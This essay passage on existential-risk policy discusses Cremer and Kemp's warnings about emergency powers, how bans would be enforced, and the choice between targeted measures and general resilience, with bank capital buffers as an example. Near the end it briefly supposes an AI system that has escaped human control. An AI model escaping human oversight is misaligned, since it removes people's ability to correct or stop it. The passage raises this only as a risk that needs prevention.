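Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that research on existential risk can itself increase the risk by recommending dangerous responses. Fear of extinction could justify almost any emergency power, and governments often keep such powers after the emergency. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which the United States used to justify great secrecy and the president's sole authority to launch an attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after accounting for the size of the disaster. This evidence is weaker because a government may use more powers when a disaster is going badly for other reasons.

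They argue that if expected value calculations treat a loss as effectively infinite, the probability needed to justify a response falls to zero, and any alarm would justify any measure. So they suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility. They also want citizens' assemblies to examine proposed measures, since ordinary people would bear the consequences, and they think researchers have been too quick to dismiss simply banning dangerous technologies.

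One reply is that doing nothing also has risks, and an assembly can't meet while a pandemic is spreading. This is a good objection to deliberating during an emergency, but governments can deliberate beforehand, when they should be setting the triggers anyway. A stronger reply is that bans need enforcement too. A worldwide ban on a weapon that anyone could make at home might require as much surveillance as the measures that Cremer and Kemp oppose. A limit on the largest AI training runs would require much less, because few organisations have enough computers. A ban is therefore more dangerous if enforcing it means monitoring more people.

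The rule for standing down also protects against abuse. An emergency power can expire after, say, 60 days unless a legislature renews it, and the official who uses it shouldn't judge whether the emergency is over.

### Targeted measures and general resilience

A targeted measure works against one hazard, while general resilience, such as food reserves or spare hospital capacity, helps against many. Suppose a targeted measure would prevent 50% of the harm if the forecast hazard is the one that occurs and none otherwise, while the same money spent on general resilience would prevent 15% either way. The targeted measure is better only if the forecast has more than a 30% chance of being right, and few of the warnings described so far are that reliable.

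Bank regulators use both. The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), lets authorities apply a buffer to just one kind of lending, such as mortgages. According to the guidance, targeted tools have fewer side effects and are easier to put in place, so authorities are less likely to delay using them. Authorities can also keep a buffer in normal times and release it after any sudden shock. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero because of COVID-19, which no measure of credit could have predicted.

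General resilience measures such as food reserves would save many lives after a nuclear war or a volcanic winter, but they wouldn't remove a permanent dictatorship or stop an AI system that had escaped human control. Those outcomes need targeted prevention even if the forecasts are poor, because by the time a warning is reliable it may be too late to act. For hazards that leave survivors, it makes sense to build reserves before any warning and to save expensive targeted measures for warnings that identify a particular hazard.
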